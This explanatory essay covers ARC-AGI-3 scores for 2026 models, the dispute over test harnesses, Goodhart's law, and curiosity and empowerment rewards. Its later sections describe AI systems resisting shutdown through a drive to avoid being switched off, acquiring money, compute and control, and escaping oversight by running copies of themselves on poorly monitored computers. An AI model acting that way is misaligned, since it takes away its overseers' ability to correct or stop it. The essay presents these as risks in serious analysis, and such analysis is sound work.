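| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Astra's result came on 3 September, less than six months after the release. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that passes observations and actions between a model and a test).

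OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The article described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with OpenAI's own setup. One of the two settings kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, whereas the official harness discarded it. The other summarised older material instead of cutting it off. Together they raised Sol's score to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

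Chollet responded that harnesses built for the benchmark are unfair, but that general settings available to every customer are acceptable if the tester reports them. ARC Prize now publishes results from both a standard harness and a "provider adapter" harness. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses the provider's own method of summarising long conversations.

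ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at its lowest reasoning setting, but at most 62.7% in the standard harness. The adapter contains no advice about the games, so the difference probably comes from what the model retains. A person who forgot most of their reasoning after every move would do worse too. The like-for-like improvement, with both models in the standard harness, is from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still very large for models released within the same year. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with 99.9% would be wrong, and TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this.

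With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could complete the games.

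Astra needed little experience of each game but a lot of computation, and people were still far cheaper. Running it on the 55 hidden games at that setting cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, whereas ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize refused to call Astra AGI, having said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and a result on 55 of them can't show that a system can acquire any skill. On 28 October, the news site EconoTimes was still reporting the same two scores.

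### Efficient learning or heavy preparation?

One explanation for these results is that models trained on ordinary objectives, such as predicting text and solving problems for reward, became efficient learners. This is what Silver and colleagues would expect from a rich enough training environment. Alternatively, developers may have trained their models on so many similar games that the hidden ones were no longer very new.

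Astra's notes support the first explanation. As it played, it invented a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to list, in order, changes to two mechanisms. When ARC Prize tested it in a separate setup where it could write code, it built a program to navigate a maze-like game, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It checked its predictions against what happened on screen. A system that had memorised solutions would not need to do this. In a statement published by OpenAI, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the model's efficiency at learning to solve new environments a step change.

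There is also evidence that a developer can't do well on the hidden games just by tuning a system to the public ones. A harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize mentions a prize-winner in the 2026 contest who found that results on the public games were a poor guide to the official leaderboard. Training on millions of varied, artificial games might work much better, but these cases are little evidence either way.

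The best evidence for preparation concerns Claude Opus 5. Anthropic developed it after ARC-AGI-3's format had become public and didn't explain its sudden lead. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved far less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning. On a Witness game with common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in less familiar ways, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning said this pattern fits training on data from the same genre.

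Kamradt replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite a far lower total score. Ning accepted that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though they were much smaller. Both comments are compatible with Opus 5 having become somewhat better at learning new games in general and much better at learning games like ARC's.

The two explanations could both be true. If a company trained a language model on a huge range of puzzle games, its approach would be much like DeepMind's with the Adaptive Agent. The model would really learn each new game from a few moves, but developers would have trained that ability for a particular family of games. The result would also be weaker evidence about ordinary training objectives, because rewarding a model for mastering unfamiliar games is close to training it to learn fast.

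This evidence strongly suggests that the models of late 2026 learn unfamiliar grid games from very little experience. It is much less certain that they would do as well in a field nobody had prepared them for.

### Goodhart's law

Hackett, who wrote before Astra's release, thinks a benchmark for intelligence is bound to fail because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a useful measure stops being useful once people make it a target. For example, if a government rewards hospitals for shorter stays, they may send patients home before they are well.

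Hackett restates the law in terms of targets and probes. A target is the thing we care about, such as intelligence, and a probe is something easier to measure that tends to go along with it. Human IQ tests can work as probes because nobody builds people to pass them, so someone who does well on the puzzles usually has wider abilities. ARC Prize publishes its test and offers money for programs that pass it, which gives engineers a strong incentive to produce the puzzle-solving without the wider abilities.

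He also argues that Chollet's requirement of novelty can't solve the problem. A benchmark that revealed nothing about its tasks would be very hard to cheat, but no one would know how to start building a system for it. To give engineers something to work on, the designers have to describe the tasks, and then engineers can guess what is coming. Hackett doubts that there is any safe amount of information in between. (He further objects that such systems have no goals of their own, which is a separate question.)

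The contest results largely support him, since the leading entries of 2024 and 2025 relied on guessing the hidden puzzles in bulk. But a new test can be informative before developers have had time to adapt to it, and ARC Prize expects to keep replacing its tests as AI improves. When ARC-AGI-3 was released, for example, models that had made rapid progress on the older puzzles scored below 1%.

But each version of the benchmark has stayed useful for less time. ARC-AGI-1 lasted from 2019 to 2024. Models passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 within about a year and a half, and on ARC-AGI-3 within six months. Making the games also took a lot of work. ARC Prize set up its own game studio and had 486 people try out 414 candidate games. Models that learn faster would also beat each new benchmark sooner, so the shorter periods alone don't show that Goodhart's law is to blame.

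Hackett's argument is also weaker against partial success. Engineers who build to a probe can still improve the target, especially if the probe includes enough varied tasks that general methods take less work than specialized ones. A second probe that nobody has built to can show how much of the improvement was real. Witness played roughly this role for Opus 5, and its results showed that some of the improvement was real.

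### How to tell the explanations apart

The training data would be the most direct evidence. If Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed how many puzzle games their models had practised on, who or what made the games, and how closely they resembled ARC's, outsiders could judge how new the hidden games were to the models. If a model had seen none, its score would be strong evidence of efficient learning. If it had seen millions, researchers could train two smaller models, one with those games and one without, and see how much of the advantage disappeared.

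Without disclosure, researchers can test models on games increasingly unlike ARC's format. If models have become better general learners, their scores should rise on these games too, but if the gains come from preparation, they should shrink as the games become less familiar. People new to the games would also need to play them, to rule out bad game design as the cause of a low score.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) partly does this by testing agents on both ARC-AGI-3 and a second benchmark, AGI Maze, which has 106 targets. The maze score compares an agent's actions with 70% of the maximum number of steps. The paper calls this threshold pragmatic rather than a calibrated human baseline, so the paper can show whether one agent beats another on both benchmarks, but not whether either learns as efficiently as a person.

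Most outside researchers also have to test on ARC's public games, because ARC Prize doesn't release the hidden ones for general academic use. *Schema* (2026), for example, tests its method for exploring unknown environments on all 25 public games. ARC Prize warns that scores on these games are not a valid measure of progress towards AGI, because nobody can rule out that a system's designers have studied them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separates results on the public games, where commercial models have no time limit, from results on the hidden contest games, where a system gets one graphics processor and nine hours. A fair test of the two explanations would need new games that their makers kept secret until the models had finished training.

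## What a system trained for intelligence would aim at

GPT-6 Astra learned ARC's games in very few moves, but its score doesn't show what it would use that ability for elsewhere, because a good learner could work towards almost anything. Developers who want a good learner can select for learning ability and let another signal, such as winning a game or following instructions, set the system's aims. Alternatively, they can reward the system directly for learning or for keeping its options open, in which case something close to intelligence becomes part of what it works towards.

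### Learning ability with aims from elsewhere

Most of the training methods described so far take the first option. The meta-learning method RL², for example, rewarded its slot-machine player for winning rather than for learning, so once the player had found the best machine, it had nothing to gain from studying the others.

The same learning method can serve opposite aims. In *Response to Blake Richards*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of AlphaZero. With one reward it learns to play chess, and with another it would learn suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces. An evaluator who measured only how fast the two programs improved might not be able to tell them apart.

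The general claim, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of ability can go with almost any final goal. A system that aimed to stay ignorant would be an exception, because it would not become very capable. AlphaZero illustrates the thesis only for a board game, where programmers can write down the reward exactly. But the example still shows that a high score for learning is not evidence of good aims.

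### Rewarding curiosity

The second option needs an intrinsic reward, which the system can calculate without a teacher or a task. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, built some of the first curious systems around 1990. A predictor forecast what the system would sense next, and the system's reward was proportional to the predictor's errors. He hoped large errors would mark places where there was something to learn.

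That fails if the errors come from randomness. Suppose a system can watch one of three screens, each of which shows 1,000 black or white dots a day. It records each day's dots in as few bits as it can, then studies them and tries again:

| Screen | Bits before study | Bits after study | Reward for surprise | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always black | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Random dots | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
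| Unfamiliar pattern | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 700 |

On the first day, the random dots and the pattern are equally surprising. By the second day, the system has partly learned the pattern, so similar dots from the pattern bring a surprise reward of only about 300, while the random dots still bring 1,000. A system rewarded for surprise will therefore end up watching random dots forever. Rewarding progress avoids this because the system never learns to record the random dots more compactly, however long it studies them.

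Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives a general formula for the second kind of reward. In its simplest form, it is

$$r_{int}(t+1) = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$$

where $h_{t+1}$ is everything the system has done and sensed so far, $p_t$ is its compressor (the program it uses to store that history) before the latest learning step, and $p_{t+1}$ is the compressor afterwards. $C$ is the number of bits each needs. Both have to store the same history, so the reward measures what the system learned and not how easy the new data happened to be. Memorising random dots earns nothing, because a program that contains them is longer by about as many bits as it saves. Schmidhuber also suggests a version that adds the logarithm of the running time to $C$, so that halving the time is worth as much as saving one bit.

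The formula can fail if a designer rewards improvements but ignores losses. A system could then forget a pattern that saves 700 bits and relearn it repeatedly, gaining 700 each time. When losses count, forgetting the pattern subtracts 700 and relearning it adds 700, for a total of zero.

Schmidhuber uses the idea to explain a great deal of human behaviour. People tire of a song they have just heard ten times, and they dislike one so strange that they can't find any order in it. Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that helps to compress countless observations of falling objects by a large amount. But what counts as noise depends on the learner. The digits of pi look random to a program that only collects statistics, although a short program can produce them all. A learner with weak methods would therefore abandon subjects in which a better one could make progress.

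In his framework, a system can pursue curiosity alongside ordinary goals by adding the intrinsic reward to an external one, such as a penalty for bumping into a wall. A sufficiently powerful learner would work out for itself when exploring helps, but he thinks building curiosity in could save an enormous amount of computation where external rewards are rare. He reports earlier experiments in which curiosity sped up the collection of external reward. He sets aside the possibility that curiosity might instead lead the system into harm.

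To act on this reward, a system has to guess where it will make progress next. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, call this a bottleneck on the way to AI that repeatedly improves itself. They treat interestingness as a rule of thumb for predicting future progress, and use Kolmogorov complexity to analyse how predictable that progress is under three assumptions about which data are likely. Slides for a related talk, Schmidhuber and Herrmann's *Position*, show the problem as a curve. As a learner puts more effort into an object, its shortest description of the object shrinks in sudden steps ("Aha!" moments) separated by stagnation. The learner has to judge from the curve so far whether to continue. This work is theoretical, so it doesn't show that training a system to be curious would make it generally intelligent.

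Critics of compression progress have pointed out that a system could also create artificial discoveries. Suppose it builds a device that encrypts a million zeros, displays the random-looking result, and then reveals the key. A description that needed about a million bits now needs perhaps a few hundred, and the system is rewarded for the difference. It can repeat this with a new key every minute. Schmidhuber expects curiosity to lead to science and art, but this device would give the system more reward than most science would.

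### Rewarding control

Empowerment is an intrinsic reward for having influence over the future. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they have no bottle to open, because they like to be prepared. Empowerment measures this preparedness as the most information that a system's actions could carry about what it will sense later:

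$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s) = \max_{p(a)} \big[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \big]$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $A$ is the action or sequence of actions, and $S'$ is what the system senses afterwards. $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The difference is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about $S'$, and $p(a)$ is the way of choosing actions that makes this difference largest.

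A robot with a switch that reliably turns a lamp on or off has 1 bit of empowerment. If the lamp ends up in the wrong state 10% of the time, empowerment drops to about 0.53 bits. If the lamp flickers at random whatever the robot does, empowerment is zero. A robot rewarded for empowerment therefore gains nothing from watching a screen of random dots, and neither does one rewarded for progress.

When every action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations the system can reach. Klyubin and colleagues introduced the measure in 2005 with a maze experiment, which Salge and colleagues describe on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and the calculation covers five steps, which gives $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible sequences, many of which end in the same cell. With no walls within reach, the agent could get to 61 cells,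 so its empowerment would be $\log_2 61 \approx 5.9$ bits. At the end of a straight, narrow corridor it could reach only 6, which gives about 2.6 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore leaves dead ends for places with more routes out. Salge and colleagues list finding central places in mazes and balancing a pole among the successful uses of empowerment.

Salge and colleagues point out that an agent seeking empowerment won't seek out a situation that offers few options, even when that is the situation people want. A robot that has to wait at the end of a corridor to receive a parcel would keep wandering off. Empowerment also doesn't encourage exploration for its own sake, since an agent that already has plenty of options has no reason to investigate anything else. They therefore consider it a complement to curiosity, and say that research has not yet settled whether it produces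 behaviour useful for a wide range of goals.

Calculating empowerment also takes a lot of computation. Looking 20 steps ahead in the maze would involve about 95 trillion action sequences. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) says that true empowerment often remains an ideal, and proposes a relatively simple approximation.

The measure doesn't depend on a task, but designers must still decide what counts as influence. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future an agent seeks to control. A household robot whose sensor covered only its own position would value open floor, while one whose sensor included the behaviour of the people in the house would value influence over them.

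Researchers can also measure empowerment without making it a system's goal. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a capability of a system and its surroundings and relates it to the energy the system uses. An engineer could compare two robots this way and then reward both only for delivering parcels.

### When useful means become the goal

Byrnes imagines an AI whose goal is to invent a better solar cell. It realises that it could work faster with more computing power, that renting the computers takes money, and that it could steal the money. Money, computers, knowledge and control would help with almost any other goal too. Many people who study AI risk therefore expect capable systems with very different goals to seek these things as a means to those goals.

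A task can limit how many resources a system needs. If it has to run 1,000 simulations, extra computers stop being useful once it can run them all in time. If its goal is control, more resources are always useful. Empowerment is the logarithm of the number of situations the system can reach, so each further bit requires doubling that number, whether from one to two or from a million to two million. The gains get harder to achieve but never stop. A curious system could likewise use a bigger laboratory after every discovery, as long as there was anything left to learn.

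Both rewards also discourage a system from letting people switch it off. A system that is off ends up in the same situation whatever it tries to do, so its empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$. Salge and colleagues call the resulting tendency a "natural drive for death aversion" and count it in favour of empowerment as a model of animals, but it would be a hazard in a powerful machine. Schmidhuber notes that the total reward his agent tries to maximise depends on how long it expects to live, and therefore on whether it can extend its life. The same is true of many agents with ordinary rewards, but an agent with a finite task loses less by being switched off once the task is done.

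This objection doesn't imply that every curious robot is dangerous. An agent that looks five steps ahead in a maze can't do much harm, however much it values control. Rewarding a system for control also doesn't guarantee that the finished system will aim at control, just as a chess program trained to win might learn to aim for captures instead. But giving a system a specific task limits its behavior less reliably than it appears to. A system that has to make exactly 100 solar cells might keep acquiring instruments to check its count. The objection is strongest for a very capable system that plans far ahead, can act freely in the world, and actually aims at learning or control.

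Designers could instead base the reward on a person's options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines empowerment for a human who shares an environment with a robot, and treats the robot's behaviour as part of that environment. A robot that blocked a doorway would lower the human's empowerment, and one that opened a locked door would raise it. Rewarding a robot for raising the human's empowerment would remove its direct incentive to gain control for itself, but would not settle whose options matter when two people want incompatible things.

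### Richards and Byrnes on loss functions

Byrnes was replying to Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, who had explained in a podcast interview why he isn't worried about AI escaping human control. *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk*, a post by his interviewer, collects the main passages. Richards thinks that every learning system has to specialise to some extent. An AI that is very good at writing code might produce another that is even better at code, but he sees no reason for the new one to be better at everything else. It might not be good at manipulating people, so he doubts that it could both improve itself and evade control. He is more afraid that people will use AI for bad purposes.

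Byrnes answers that Richards is picturing a system that already contains every skill it will use, whereas Byrnes has in mind one that can build what it lacks. Folding proteins and directing traffic have little in common, but working out how to build a machine for either job draws on many of the same abilities. He thinks the mathematician John von Neumann, given 30 years, the relevant research and enough money, might have built either machine. In the comments on the interview post, another reader adds that a coding AI might not need to manipulate anybody, because it could break into poorly monitored computers and run copies of itself there.

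Richards made his prediction before the models of 2026, which can write programs, do advanced mathematics and play unfamiliar games. That breadth counts against the idea that skill at code will stay isolated. But it doesn't show that each improvement in code will improve everything else, which is the claim Richards denied.

Byrnes's other argument starts from a point he and Richards agree on, that the brain's cortex runs a learning algorithm that adjusts its connections to reduce one or more losses. Byrnes estimates that well over 90% of the brain's volume is devoted to learning of this general kind, and that genes more or less fix the rest, which includes the circuits behind innate drives such as hunger and friendliness. If researchers worked out the learning algorithm and copied it, their machine could learn like a person, but it would have human drives only if somebody also worked out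 those drives and built them in. Byrnes says that developers have no scientific theory for determining which loss functions would make such a machine try to bring about a good future. He doesn't think anyone even knows how to guarantee that it won't try to exterminate humanity.

One commenter replied that a system's architecture matters more than its loss function. The commenter claimed to be able to design, for any reward function, an agent that would score very highly and destroy the world. Byrnes accepted that there may be no safe loss function, and that nobody can predict an agent's behavior from its reward alone. But he had specified the architecture, a learning system like the brain's, and thought that its loss functions would then matter a great deal.

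Richards and Byrnes disagree mostly about what future systems will be able to do. If Richards is right about specialisation, a system with bad aims will be easier to contain, but its aims will be no better. Byrnes's argument about drives therefore holds even if he is too confident about how general such a system would be. It also gives reason to doubt that building a better learner will ensure that the learner has good aims.

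### Hackett's case for goals of a system's own

Hackett, who criticised ARC for encouraging people to build to the test, goes further and calls the use of reward signals "antithetical to the emergence of intelligence". He compares developers who train with rewards to farmers who breed animals. A farmer who wants fat pigs, he argues, replaces the animals' goals with his own, and the intelligence involved is the farmer's.

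Hackett's argument depends on two meanings of "adapt". A runner who slows down to finish a long race adapts to preserve a goal, whereas old trousers adapt to their owner's waist merely by stretching. Hackett considers only the first kind intelligent, and he thinks reward-trained systems are limited to the second. If the reward is an outside pressure, the system has no other goal to preserve, and if the reward is the system's goal, it has no other pressure to overcome.

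The second half of that dilemma is wrong. To earn a reward in a game, a player has to cope with walls, opponents and hidden rules. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learned from rewards, improved over repeated attempts at most new tasks. When one approach failed, it could try another to reach the same goal, much as the runner changes pace. Reward-trained systems can therefore adapt in Hackett's first sense, at least on the kinds of task researchers have tested.

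Hackett could reply that the goal was never the agent's own. He says that when a child picks up a native language without effort, the intelligence belongs to evolution, while an adult who struggles through a second language for personal reasons deserves the credit. But this concerns where an ability and its goals came from. Two identical robots, one produced by a developer's rewards and the other by natural selection, would cope with a new situation equally well. People didn't choose hunger or curiosity either. Hackett answers that natural selection has no purpose. That does distinguish it from a developer, but it doesn't make the evolved robot any better at learning.

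Hackett's argument is more convincing when it concerns which problems a system takes up. He points out that a meteor could kill any animal, but only humans would see it as a problem to solve. A language model that nobody prompts doesn't look for problems. Intrinsic rewards are one way to change that, since a system rewarded for curiosity can pick its own experiments. Hackett would probably still object that the designer chose to make the system curious.

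Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, reaches a similar position from biology. He argues that things matter to organisms because their survival depends on their surroundings, and that unless an AI is an artificial organism, its intelligence belongs to its creators. An AI with its own intelligence would also have its own goals, which might conflict with its programmer's. Hackett accepts much the same consequence, and says his essay is about giving up the dream of intelligence we can control. Someone who wants a machine to learn new jobs quickly doesn't need to give up that control, because a system can do that with goals that people gave it.
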